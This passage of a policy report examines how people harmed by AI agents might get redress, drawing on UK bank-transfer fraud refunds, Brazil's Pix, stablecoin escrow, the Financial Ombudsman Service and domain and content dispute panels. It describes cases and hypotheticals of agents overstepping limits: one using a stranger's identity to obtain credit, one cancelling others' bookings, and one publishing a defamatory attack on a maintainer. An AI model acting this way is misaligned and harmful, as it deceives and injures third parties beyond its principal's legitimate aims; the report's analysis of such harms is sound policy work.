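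There was usually little left to freeze, because fraudsters moved the money on within minutes and the original mechanism covered only the first account that received it. According to Brazilian press reports based on central bank data, victims got back less than 10 per cent of the money they claimed, and losses to Pix fraud were about R$4.9 billion in 2024, some 70 per cent more than the year before.

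The central bank has since made two changes. From October 2025, banks had to let customers start a claim in their banking app, which saves time. A new version of the mechanism also traces the money into later accounts and freezes it there. Banks could adopt this version from November 2025 and were required to from February 2026. Victims should get any recovered money within 11 days of complaining.

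At a recovery rate of 10 per cent, a Brazilian who lost R$6,000 would get R$600 back, while the kitchen customer gets £5,900. But Brazil's mechanism costs banks much less, and it takes the money from the thieves. It cannot recover the money once somebody has withdrawn it as cash or used it to buy cryptocurrency, however many accounts it can trace. The two approaches would work well together, because a bank that has already paid the victim has good reason to trace the money.

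### What the UK design offers people harmed by agents

The UK rule doesn't require victims to find the fraudster, whereas Shambaugh's search for the operator stalled. A victim already knows her own bank, and the account number she paid identifies the receiving bank. Both are solvent, regulated firms with a duty to pay, and both can help prevent further fraud. Her bank can question an unusual payment, and the receiving bank can refuse or close suspicious accounts, which it had little financial reason to do while it lost nothing when fraudsters used them.

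A similar rule could cover some harms that agents cause. In the case of the tennis player whose court a stranger's agent gave away, the booking site could refund her within days and collect half from the company that hosted the agent, which it could identify from the agent ID in its log. The hosting company could then decide whether to pursue its own customer. Nobody would first have to establish whether the stranger told his agent to cancel other people's bookings.

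This works because her loss is a known sum and two companies handled the cancellation. It would not suit an article that damages somebody's reputation, because there is no obvious amount to refund. It also would not suit an agent running on a hobbyist's computer, because no hosting company is there to pay the other half.

Making only two parties pay can also leave out others who contributed to the loss. According to UK Finance, 66 per cent of UK scam cases in 2025 started online, yet platforms contribute nothing to refunds. Some of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought this made the rule less effective. So far, the Payment Systems Regulator has responded by promising publicity. Its *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* says that data on which platforms fraudsters use will be published at the end of 2026. A scheme for agents that charged only hosts and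 booking sites would also leave out the developer.

The existing rule fits less well when the victim's own agent sends the money. Suppose the kitchen customer had told an agent to pay her builder's invoices, and the fake invoice fooled the agent. Pay.UK's rules count consent to a series of payments as authorisation, so her general instruction might be enough. But the fraud must also deceive "a Consumer", and she never saw the invoice. Similarly, under the regulator's guidance on human helpers, a payment that an accountant or lawyer makes can qualify if the client personally authorised it.

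If her bank refuses on that ground, she could argue that the payment was unauthorised and claim under the older refund rules. The bank would reply that she gave the agent permission to pay. She could lose both arguments even though a fraudster took her money.

The rule covers only fraud, so it doesn't help a customer whose agent makes an honest mistake, such as paying her builder £6,000 instead of £600. Her bank can ask for the money back, but if the builder refuses, she would have to sue him. The return mechanism in Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, doesn't cover a customer's own mistakes either.

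### When an agent pays in stablecoins

Agents can also pay without a bank. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for a web page or a data service as part of an ordinary web request. The site replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment, usually in USDC, a stablecoin worth one dollar, and a blockchain (a shared public ledger) records the transfer within seconds. This makes it practical to pay a cent or less, and the protocol's supporters see the lack of chargebacks as an advantage.

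The person who lost the money has very little protection. The UK rule covers only Faster Payments and CHAPS. In January 2025, the US CFPB proposed extending Regulation E, which protects debit card users, to some stablecoin accounts, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

It is also unclear who would take the place of the two banks. The paying wallet may be software on the operator's own computer, and the recipient may be an address with no name attached. Token issuers and exchanges come closest. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at an address and does so when a court or the authorities require it, but this only stops the recipient from spending the money and doesn't return it. An exchange where the recipient swaps tokens for ordinary money normally has to check the recipient's identity, so a refund rule could apply to it as the UK rule applies to the receiving bank. A recipient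 who spends the tokens directly would avoid the exchange.

Several designs instead add a delay by placing the payment in escrow, where a neutral holder keeps it until the deal is complete. The holder is a smart contract, a blockchain program that moves money only under fixed conditions.

| Design | How it holds the money | Who decides on a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Circle's Refund Protocol (2025) | For a set period after payment | An arbiter, who can only release it to the seller or return it to the buyer |
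| Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol (2025), built with the shopping platform Shopify | Until the seller collects it, much as a hotel reserves money on a card | The seller or the service running the payment; the buyer can reclaim it after a deadline |
| ERC-8183, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain (2026) | Until the seller's agent delivers the work | An evaluator, which the buyer names at the start and which may itself be software |

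Suppose an agent pays $40 for a dataset and the file is empty. Under Circle's design, the agent or its user could complain during the holding period, and the arbiter could send the $40 back. The restriction on the arbiter is clever because a dishonest arbiter could decide wrongly but could not take the money.

Escrow has drawbacks that the UK rule doesn't. The seller waits for its money, which defeats much of the purpose of instant payment. An arbiter's time is worth more than most of these purchases, so somebody has to automate the decision or leave disputes over a few cents undecided. Escrow can also return only money that is still in the contract. If the user discovers a year later that the dataset was fabricated, no firm owes her a refund, whereas the kitchen customer had 13 months to claim.

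Both sides also have to choose escrow, so it protects buyers and sellers who already deal with each other. It doesn't help a stranger whose wallet a thief's agent empties, because the agent will send the tokens straight to the thief's address.

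## An ombudsman for complaints: the UK Financial Ombudsman Service

A customer whose bank refuses a refund after a transfer scam can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament created as a free alternative to the courts. It decides disputes about bank accounts, loans, insurance and investments. Most complainants are customers of the firm they complain about, but some have never dealt with it. Scam victims have been able to complain about firms they had no dealings with only since 2019.

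### From the firm to the ombudsman

The customer first complains to the firm, which usually has eight weeks to answer. If she is unhappy with the answer, she generally has six months to take her complaint to the service. An investigator there collects evidence from both sides and says who should win. Either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. The decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and she can then enforce an award through the county court. If she rejects it, she can still sue.

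The Financial Ombudsman Service can award up to £455,000 for events since April 2019. An award can cover distress and inconvenience as well as financial loss, but not pain and suffering from an injury. A complainant who accepts an award usually gives up the right to sue for the rest of the loss.

Firms fund the Financial Ombudsman Service through a levy, set at £86 million across the industry for the year from April 2026, and a fee of £680 per case, which a firm normally pays even if it wins. A bank that is sure it is right about a £100 dispute can therefore save money by paying the customer. This helps people with small claims, but it also rewards weak claims. Claims management companies and other professional representatives now also pay £80 per case when their client wins and £260 when the firm wins, in which case the firm's fee falls to £500.

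The ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case", taking into account the law, regulators' rules, codes of practice and good industry practice at the time. In 2008 the Court of Appeal confirmed, in a case brought by the advice firm Heather Moor & Edgecomb, that an ombudsman may depart from the law if the decision explains why. The Supreme Court's ruling in Philipp's case has therefore not stopped ombudsmen from ordering refunds where a bank missed obvious signs of fraud. The same freedom could help people harmed by agents, whose claims in court often fail because their loss is purely financial.

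An ombudsman can also order either party to hand over documents. A court can treat an unexcused refusal as contempt, and the ombudsman can hold the missing documents against whoever refused. Shambaugh had no comparable way to get the operator's prompts. But the ombudsman's power covers only the parties to the complaint, so an ombudsman investigating a bank cannot order records from the AI company whose agent sent the payment.

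### Complainants who are not customers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, sets out who may complain in *DISP 2.7 Is the complainant eligible?* The complainant must be a consumer, a small business, a small charity or trust, or a guarantor, and must have a relationship with the firm that appears on a fixed list. The list covers customers and also several kinds of people who are not customers.

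| Who may complain without being a customer | About whom |
|---|---|
| Someone facing demands for a debt under a credit agreement | The lender or debt collector |
| Someone with a credit record | The company holding the record |
| Someone an insurance policy was meant to benefit | The insurer |
| Someone wrongly labelled as politically exposed, which triggers extra checks | The firm that applied the label |
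| A victim of an alleged transfer scam | A firm involved in the transfer, including the bank that received the money |

A firm can harm most of these people without their ever choosing to deal with it. For instance, a debt collector can pursue the wrong person, who can't avoid this by choosing a different firm. Many bystanders harmed by AI agents are in the same position.

The list has odd gaps. A person hit by an insured driver can sue the driver's insurer directly but can't complain about the insurer to the ombudsman. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2026) describes an executor whose dealings with a dead person's bank went badly. The ombudsman service agreed that the bank had made avoidable errors, but it could not compensate the executor for their own distress because the executor was not the bank's customer.

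### How scam victims gained the right in 2019

Before 2019, a scam victim could complain about her own bank but not about the bank where the fraudster had an account. In September 2016 the consumer group Which? made a "super-complaint", a formal procedure that obliges a regulator to respond. The FCA's *Authorised push payment fraud* (2018) describes the proposal that followed, in which the FCA and the ombudsman service would let victims complain about the receiving bank. Nineteen organisations and firms sent written responses.

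Most respondents supported the change. One argued that the FCA had no legal power to make it and that it would set a dangerous precedent. The FCA replied that it did, and that many victims' real grievance was that the receiving bank had not done enough to stop the fraud.

A few respondents objected that the victim had no contract with the receiving bank. The FCA thought that receiving banks should have to answer such complaints even without a contract.

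Others feared that the two banks would pass the victim back and forth, with weeks of waiting at each. The FCA's rules allow banks to forward complaints to each other, and the FCA expected victims to get a single or joint reply. If the case reaches an ombudsman, the ombudsman can divide the award between the banks.

The new rule took effect on 31 January 2019, a little over two years after the super-complaint. It added one item to the list, covering anyone who sent money because of an alleged scam and is complaining about a firm "involved in the transfer". One respondent wanted to include every bank that the money later passed through, but the FCA's definition covers only the victim's own payment. The change didn't need a new Act of Parliament, because the existing one lets the FCA decide who is eligible.

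The FCA could use the same power for people harmed by agents. For example, it could let someone complain about a payment firm if an agent misused their name through it. But the precedent only widened who can complain. Under *Part XVI The Ombudsman Scheme* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the compulsory scheme covers only authorised financial firms, electronic money issuers and payment providers. OpenAI, GitHub and the operator of the agent in Shambaugh's case are none of these, and adding them would take new legislation.

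### Results and what complainants think of them

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) records 214,872 new cases and 224,261 resolved ones. The service upheld 30 per cent of complaints, down from 34 per cent the year before, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. This rate probably understates how often customers are right, because the case fee gives firms a reason to settle strong complaints early.

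Excluding complaints about car loan commission, the Financial Ombudsman Service resolved 46 per cent of cases within three months and 77 per cent within six. These times run from when it opens a case, so they exclude the eight weeks the firm has to respond. It is unclear whether the six-month figure improved, because the annual report gives the previous year's figure as both 72 and 83 per cent. Between April and June 2026, the service closed 51 per cent of cases within three months of starting to investigate. It upheld 26 per cent, or 30 per cent excluding the car loan cases.

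Of the people who came to the service directly, 59 per cent said they had confidence in it. The service points out that people's views depend partly on whether they won. Naomi Creutzfeldt and Ben Bradford tested this in a 2016 paper in *Law & Society Review*, using a survey of recent users of British ombudsmen. People who thought the process was fair were more willing to accept the decision, even after allowing for the result. But they answered the survey only afterwards, so losing may have made the process seem less fair.

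Sharon Gilad, who studied the Financial Ombudsman Service from the inside, argued in 2008 that its staff both hold firms to account and talk complainants out of unrealistic expectations. The second job has a legitimate purpose, since somebody has to explain to people why they lost, but it means that a complainant's satisfaction does not prove the decision was correct.

There is less evidence on whether ombudsmen change how firms behave. Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh found that after America's CFPB began publishing mortgage complaints, lenders with more complaints lost more applications. The British service also publishes figures for individual firms, so it may exert similar pressure. But this pressure comes from customers who go elsewhere, and they may not care much about harm to third parties.

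The service still refers some businesses to regulators because they have not learned from its earlier decisions. A general rule may do more than individual decisions. Complaints to the service about fraud and scams fell by 14 per cent last year, and it thinks the reimbursement rule for bank transfers is part of the reason.

### Delay, mass claims and the lack of an appeal

The service had 157,990 unresolved cases at the end of March 2026. It could not move forward with 92,956 of them, mostly about car loan commission, until courts or regulators settled the underlying questions. It is planning for 273,100 complaints in 2027/28, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026).

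Like chargebacks, the service has to handle complaints one at a time, even when the same problem affects many people. Each resolved case cost it £1,175 on average last year, so many complaints about one faulty shopping agent would be very expensive.

Charging professional representatives has helped to reduce the number of cases they bring, from 152,772 in the year before the charge to 51,253 in the year after it began. The share of complaints that people withdrew or abandoned also fell, from 35 to 18 per cent, which suggests that many of the cases no longer brought were weak, though some good ones have probably been lost too.

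Firms complain that decisions are hard to predict, because each depends on its own facts and none binds the next ombudsman. Firms also have no ordinary right of appeal, though a firm that loses can ask a court for judicial review, which tests whether the ombudsman acted lawfully and rationally but does not retry the case. The usual reply is that appeals would bring back the cost and delay the service exists to avoid. To make decisions more consistent, the service introduced sets of standard questions for its caseworkers in September 2025, starting with investment scams and two kinds of credit complaint.

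According to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Ombudsman Service*, the government says the service has acted as a "quasi-regulator" in a small but significant minority of cases. Its Financial Services and Markets Bill would require an ombudsman to find that a firm acted fairly if it followed the relevant FCA rules as intended. The Bill would also make the service ask the FCA when a rule is unclear, bar most complaints after ten years, and give the FCA more power over mass claims. It would not create an ordinary appeal. The Bill was still in the House of Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

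Lord Sikka said in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate* that the new test would let firms win by ticking the right boxes. The Centre for Responsible Credit thinks it would make redress much harder to get. The test could be hardest on people who are not customers, because most FCA conduct rules cover how firms treat their customers, and a firm could follow all of them and still harm someone who isn't one.

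Other changes don't depend on the Bill. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) announced new grounds for dismissing complaints. From 1 October 2026, an ombudsman can dismiss a complaint that the police or another complaints scheme is dealing with, one where the complainant has suffered no financial loss and no serious distress or inconvenience, or one worth far more than the award limit. Consumer groups feared that people would be sent to bodies, particularly the police, that can't compensate them. The service replied that it will judge each case individually. Under the old grounds, it dismissed only about 1,000 of more than 225,000 complaints in 2024/25.

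It is also piloting having staff check that a complaint is ready to investigate, starting with fraud cases. Missing information currently delays the first assessment of a case by more than three weeks on average. But in a YouGov survey, about a quarter of people said that earlier requests for information might put them off complaining. People harmed by agents would be especially likely to be put off, since somebody else usually holds the evidence.

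### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended in its 2023 report *Regulating AI in the UK* that the government explore an "AI ombudsman" to help people resolve disputes. The report left the design open.

Proposals for ombudsmen to oversee online platforms are more detailed, and many platform companies now sell agents. In 2019 Australia's competition regulator recommended an ombudsman for digital platforms with powers to demand information, make binding decisions, order compensation and have scam content removed. It suggested first checking whether the existing telecoms ombudsman, which phone and internet companies fund, could do the job.

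Australia has since moved towards a single complaints body for one type of harm, scams. Its Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 allows the government to impose duties on banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms, and the government chose the country's financial ombudsman to hear complaints against all of them. This goes further than the British change of 2019 because it includes companies that are not financial firms.

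A committee of British MPs and peers proposed an online safety ombudsman in 2021 for people whose complaints to the largest platforms had failed. The government rejected the proposal, partly because it doubted that an ombudsman would work well where complaints are complex and money is not usually the right remedy. That objection applies to the article about Shambaugh, who had lost no money, but it is a weak reason to leave out people with an unwanted bill or a cancelled booking.

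None of these bodies settled how a scheme for AI agents would be funded. The obvious approach is a levy on companies that sell or host agents, plus a fee for each case. A £680 fee would be a serious expense for a two-person start-up but not for OpenAI, so small developers would need a lower fee or some free cases. Companies would also pay for complaints about people who run open models at home and contribute nothing to the scheme.

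### A laptop bought in the wrong name

Suppose a man in Canada asks his AI agent to get a laptop for his daughter, a student in Leeds. The agent finds one for £900 on credit. The lender accepts only British applicants, so the agent enters the details of a woman who used to rent the daughter's flat. Two months later, the lender demands payment from the woman and reports a missed instalment on her credit record. A landlord turns her down because of the missed instalment, and she ends up paying £400 more in rent.

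| Possible respondent | The existing service | An AI ombudsman covering companies that offer agents in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| The British lender | Can order it to drop the debt, correct the record and pay compensation | Would probably leave it to the existing service |
| The American company hosting the agent | No power, since it is not a financial firm | Could demand its logs and order it to pay |
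| The man in Canada | No power | Could ask the host to pass on a claim, but could hardly collect from him |

The woman can use the existing service even though she never borrowed anything, because the lender is demanding money from her. She doesn't have to know that an agent filled in the form. The lender has already lost £900, and fighting her complaint would cost it another £680, so it will probably drop the debt quickly.

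The £400 is less certain. If the lender checked the application properly and corrected the record promptly, an ombudsman might decide that it had treated her fairly and owed her nothing more. The Bill would make that outcome more likely if the lender had followed the FCA's rules. She would then need to claim the £400 from the host or the man.

The existing scheme can't reach the man because he isn't a financial firm and because, according to the FCA's *Which complaints can be dealt with under the Financial Ombudsman Service?*, its scope also depends on where the activity took place. Even if a new law let an AI ombudsman cover individuals, it would have trouble enforcing a decision against him. He has no licence to lose, whereas a bank that ignores an ombudsman risks its licence. Collecting £400 would mean asking a Canadian court to enforce the decision of a British body that isn't a court,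 which would cost well over £400.

An AI ombudsman could instead make the host pay, as a refund rule for agents might. The host has the man's payment details, and its terms could require him to repay it. The host would object that it did nothing wrong. That may be true in this example, but an agent that invents an applicant's identity suggests a faulty product as well as a careless user. If the man had run the agent himself, the woman would have only the lender to turn to.

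With two ombudsmen, each could dismiss her complaint because the other was dealing with it. The 2018 solution, in which firms forward complaints to each other and an ombudsman divides the award, would work here only if the two ombudsmen could decide complaints jointly. Australia avoids this problem by having a single body.

### Rights to know that AI was involved

The woman knew whom to complain about because the lender had written to her. Someone whose booking disappears gets no letter, so she must rely on whatever right she has to be told that an agent was responsible.

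The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless that is obvious. This rule covers someone who receives a message from an agent, but not someone whose slot the agent cancels through a website. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to a regulator, but the regulator can't award compensation.

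Data protection law in Britain and the EU gives people stronger rights to challenge significant decisions that organisations make about them entirely by automated means. They can generally ask for a human to review the decision and contest the result. The woman in Leeds could use these rights against the lender if software alone approved the loan. Losing a tennis court is probably not significant enough to qualify.

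American rules are patchier. In 2024 a federal memorandum told government agencies to notify people affected by certain AI systems and let them opt out or appeal. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, point out that its April 2025 replacement kept appeals but dropped notice and the opt-out. Someone can therefore have a right to appeal an AI decision they were never told about. Colorado's AI Act would have required companies to notify people and offer appeals when AI contributed to important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, but the state replaced it in May 2026.

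Gaikwad and colleagues also read 49 policy documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document says that it creates no enforceable right. The study focuses on one state and on governments' own use of AI, so it provides little evidence about private companies.

Private individuals have the fewest duties. The EU's AI Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and data protection law has a similar exemption for purely personal activities. The man in Canada would probably not have to notify the woman under either law, even if he lived in Leeds.

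## Dispute panels for domain names and online content

No complaints body could make the man in Canada answer to the woman whose name his agent had used. Trademark owners with a similar problem have a remedy. Under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which dates from 1999, a company can ask a panel to take away a web address that abuses its trademark, even if it never finds the person who registered it. The European Union has since set up online dispute resolution for social media posts and for shopping, but has had much more trouble getting companies to cooperate.

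### How registrants agree in advance

People register domain names through registrars, which are companies accredited by ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system. NIPC Law's *Introduction to Domain Name Dispute Resolution* (2015) quotes the clause in ICANN's standard contract that requires registrars to follow ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (UDRP, 1999). Under its first paragraph, the policy is also part of every customer's registration agreement.

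Anyone who registers a .com address agrees to answer complaints from trademark owners they have never dealt with. They can't avoid this by choosing another registrar, because every registrar that sells .com addresses must impose the same condition. Registries for country endings such as .uk set their own rules, and many have adopted the UDRP or a similar policy.

### What the trademark owner must prove

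The trademark owner has to prove all three of these points:

- The address is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
- The registrant has no right to the address or legitimate interest in it.
- The registrant registered the address in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

Registering a domain name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner at a profit counts as bad faith, and so does luring customers by imitating a brand. A registrant has a legitimate interest if people commonly know them by the name, if they ran a genuine business under it before they heard of the dispute, or if they use it fairly and without profit, for example to criticise a company.

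The person behind an agent may never have heard of the trademark, which can make bad faith seem an awkward test. Panels met this problem years ago, when speculators used programs to register domain names in bulk. According to the third edition of the overview of panel decisions (2017) by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, panels have treated registrants who deliberately failed to check for trademarks as wilfully blind, and so responsible for the result. An operator who let an agent choose domain names and never looked at them would probably lose on the same ground.

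### From complaint to transfer

Suppose an agent registers an address one letter different from a bakery's and uses it to send fake invoices.

1. **Complaint.** The bakery files online with one of the bodies that ICANN has approved, of which WIPO is the largest. WIPO's standard fee has long been $1,500 for a single panelist and up to five addresses, or $4,000 for three panelists. The bakery pays all of it, unless the registrant asks for three panelists, in which case they split the cost.
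2. **Lock.** The registrar has two business days to lock the address, so that the registrant can't move it elsewhere, and to tell WIPO who registered it. The bakery can then add the name to its complaint.
3. **Response.** The registrant has 20 days to reply. If they don't, the case goes ahead without them.
4. **Decision.** The panel normally decides within 14 days of its appointment, from documents alone.
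5. **Waiting period.** The registrar waits ten business days and then carries out the decision, unless the registrant shows that they have filed a court case.

The process takes about two months. The third step matters most for tracing, because the registrar can carry out the decision even if the name on the registration is false. Since 2018, when European privacy law led registrars to hide most registrants' details, complainants have often had to file without the registrant's name.

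The panel can only cancel the address or transfer it to the complainant. It can't award damages or costs, so the bakery never gets its $1,500 back, and a customer who paid a fake invoice gets nothing. The registrant can also buy a similar address the next day for a few dollars.

A registrant who wants to stop a transfer ordered under the UDRP must sue in a court that the complainant accepted when it filed, usually one where the registrar or the registrant is based. How much this helps depends on the country. American law expressly lets registrants ask a court to restore a domain name, but an English judge held in 2015 that losing a UDRP case doesn't give a registrant a separate right to sue.

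### Caseload and claims of bias

WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain name cases in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024 and 6,192 in 2023, the previous record, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). Combined decisions by WIPO and Forum, the main American provider, were flat at 8,236. WIPO (2026) counts more than 80,000 cases over 25 years. In one 2025 case, the registrant's use of the domain name nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account.

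In recent years, complainants have won a transfer or cancellation in more than nine in ten of the cases WIPO's panels decided. This is partly because the cases are clear, since a company is unlikely to pay $1,500 to bring a weak complaint and a fraudster is unlikely to defend a fake bank website.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, suspected bias as well. In 2001 he examined just over 3,000 decisions and found that complainants won 83 per cent of cases before one panelist but 60 per cent before three. The provider picks a single panelist, but both sides help pick a panel of three. The complainant also chooses the provider, which gives providers a commercial reason to please complainants. Complainants won 63 per cent of cases at eResolution, a Canadian provider that closed in late 2001, against more than 80 per cent at its two larger rivals.

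The International Trademark Association replied in 2002 that Geist had not accounted for registrants who never responded. These registrants nearly always lose, and their cases usually go to one panelist because neither side has asked for three. That probably explains much of the gap in complainants' win rates between one-panelist and three-panelist cases, but providers still have a commercial incentive to favor complainants, who choose the provider. ICANN could remove this incentive by assigning cases to providers at random.

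Some trademark owners also abuse the process to try to take an address from somebody entitled to it, which panels call reverse domain name hijacking. Isenberg (2025), in *Domain Dispute Digest*, found that panels made this finding in 1.3 per cent of decisions in the second quarter of 2025, and called such cases "incredibly uncommon". That rate implies roughly a hundred findings a year. The number of abusive complaints is probably higher, since a panel may deny a weak complaint without calling it abusive. Panels can't fine the complainant, so a company that tries this risks only its fee and some embarrassment, while the registrant may have to pay a lawyer.

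Despite these complaints, neither side has turned against the system. In December 2025, WIPO and the Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain name investors, published a joint review that recommended keeping the system's main design and making improvements that had broad support.

### Complaints about posts under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 21 lets people take a platform's decision about a post or an account to an independent dispute body. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the text, which covers people whose posts the platform restricted and people who reported someone else's post that the platform left up. A bystander attacked online by an agent is in the second group. Her complaint is about the platform's decision, so she doesn't need to know who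 runs the agent.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), national regulators certify out-of-court dispute settlement bodies, and the complainant chooses among those that cover her subject and language. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine. Complaining is free or costs a nominal fee. If the complainant wins, the platform pays all the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she owes the platform nothing unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech telecoms regulator's guide *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*.

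A dispute panel's decision under the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't bind the platform, though it would have under the European Commission's first draft in 2020. A Verfassungsblog post, *The Digital Services Act wants you to "sue" Facebook over content decisions* (2021), objected that the draft created private "quasi-courts" that were incompatible with EU law. Wimmers (2021), in *The Out-of-court dispute settlement mechanism in the Digital Services Act*, called the mechanism a disservice to its own goals. Lawmakers then weakened it, and the final text only requires both sides to engage in good faith. Either side can still go to court.

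### What the dispute bodies have achieved

Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible. The centre decided more than 10,200 disputes in that period, taking 65 days on average (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

| Complaint | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share that went against the platform |
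|---|---|---|---|
| The platform suspended my account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The platform removed my post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up a post I reported | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Across all three groups, the platform was wrong in 59 per cent of the cases in which the centre saw the content. People tend to challenge the decisions they feel surest are wrong, so this doesn't mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong.

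In another 7,378 cases, 72 per cent of all its decisions, the centre never saw the content. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre can rule in the user's favour by default. A default ruling gives the platform little reason to change its mind, since nobody has examined whether the platform was right. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account suspension cases. YouTube at first sent none, saying the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the centre have since agreed on how to share the data.

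People who report a post are better off because the centre can usually follow the link and read the post. The same should be true of most content that an agent publishes.

The best figures on compliance come from User Rights, a Berlin-based body. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that platforms handled the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9 per cent of cases. The rate was close to 90 per cent at TikTok and about 13 per cent at Meta. These figures make the platforms look more cooperative than they were, because they include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and it had nothing to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and fewer than 7 per cent at Meta. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights, but the differences between companies are too large to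 result from favourable counting. The same law applies to all of them, so the result depends mostly on whether the company chooses to cooperate.

Appeals Centre Europe has no consistent data on whether platforms comply with its decisions. Three groups that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the cases in which it reviewed a post. It sided with them in 68 per cent of those cases, but knows of only a handful in which the platform then acted. In another case, it found that a TikTok video broke the platform's rules. The video used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine, and it was still up in mid-April.

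Some complaints succeed before anyone rules on them. User Rights first sends the complainant's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8 per cent of completed cases, though the rate was more than half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another. Platforms' internal appeals handle far more cases. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites Commission figures showing that platforms reversed about 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally.

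### The EU shopping platform that businesses ignored

In 2016 the EU opened its Online Dispute Resolution platform, a website that let consumers complain about anything they had bought online and forwarded their complaints to the trader. If the trader agreed to take part, the two sides chose an approved dispute body, such as an ombudsman or arbitration board, to handle the complaint. Online traders had to link to the platform from their own websites, but they didn't have to take part in dispute resolution.

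In 2020 the European Online Dispute Resolution (ODR) platform had 3.3 million visitors, who submitted 17,461 complaints. The European Commission's *Functioning of the European ODR Platform* (2021) describes the outcomes of these complaints.

| Outcome | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Closed automatically because the trader had not agreed within 30 days | 89% |
| Refused by the trader | 6% |
| Withdrawn by the consumer | 4% |
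| Reached a dispute body | 1% |

About 175 complaints therefore reached anyone who could help decide them, roughly one for every 19,000 visitors. Some of the other complaints may still have helped. In a survey of people who had complained or asked the trader for direct talks, 20 per cent said their dispute was resolved, on the platform or elsewhere, but the survey can't show whether the platform contributed.

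The EU decided in 2024 to close its Online Dispute Resolution platform. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024) reports that about 200 cases a year reached a dispute body across the Union, and concludes that this did not justify the cost. The platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July.

A new EU directive keeps participation in alternative dispute resolution voluntary but sets a deadline for traders to respond. Conventus Law's *The New Alternative Dispute Resolution Framework* explains that traders based in the EU will have 20 working days, or 30 in complex cases, to tell a dispute body whether they will take part. Each country decides what happens to traders that don't reply. EAPIL's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes* (2026) adds that the directive also covers sellers outside the EU that target European consumers, and that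 countries have until March 2028 to pass the laws it requires.

### Who holds the disputed asset

The UDRP works largely because registrars control the domain name and have no stake in who keeps it. A registrar that ignored a panel's decision would break its contract with ICANN and could lose its business. Under the DSA, the company that controls the post also made the decision the user is challenging. On the EU platform for shopping disputes, no intermediary held the customer's money, because it had already gone to the trader.

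Online marketplaces, like registrars, can enforce decisions without a court when they can reach the payment. Ethan Katsh and Orna Rabinovich-Einy report in *Digital Justice* (2017) that eBay's system handled more than 60 million disputes a year. The British Columbia tribunal that ruled against Air Canada has no such intermediary and relies on the courts for enforcement, which is possible only if the defendant can be identified and has assets.

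Participation in a dispute scheme can be compulsory even where the law doesn't require it. Anyone who wants a .com address, including a fraudster, has to accept the UDRP. The European Commission's evaluation of consumer dispute schemes describes a voluntary Spanish scheme for misleading advertising, which about 4,000 traders have joined. Its decisions bind them, and the Commission found that it usually resolves disputes within 15 days, but a trader that means to mislead people is unlikely to join.

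A UDRP panelist can reach a decision from a few documents because the question is limited to whether one domain name abuses one trademark. Panelists generally decline cases that depend on a contract or on a serious dispute about who owns the trademark. If they accepted these cases, they would need witnesses and hearings, and the fee would be far higher.

### An agent's defamatory post

Suppose an agent publishes an article that falsely claims a software maintainer in Lyon faked her test results, similar to MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh.

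The UDRP would rarely help her. If the article is on a site such as GitHub, the domain name belongs to the host and is unrelated to her name. If the agent registered a domain name containing her name, she would have to show that her name works as a trademark. WIPO reports that the rapper Snoop Dogg recovered a domain name this way in 2025, but few maintainers could. Even if she won, the agent could post the same article elsewhere.

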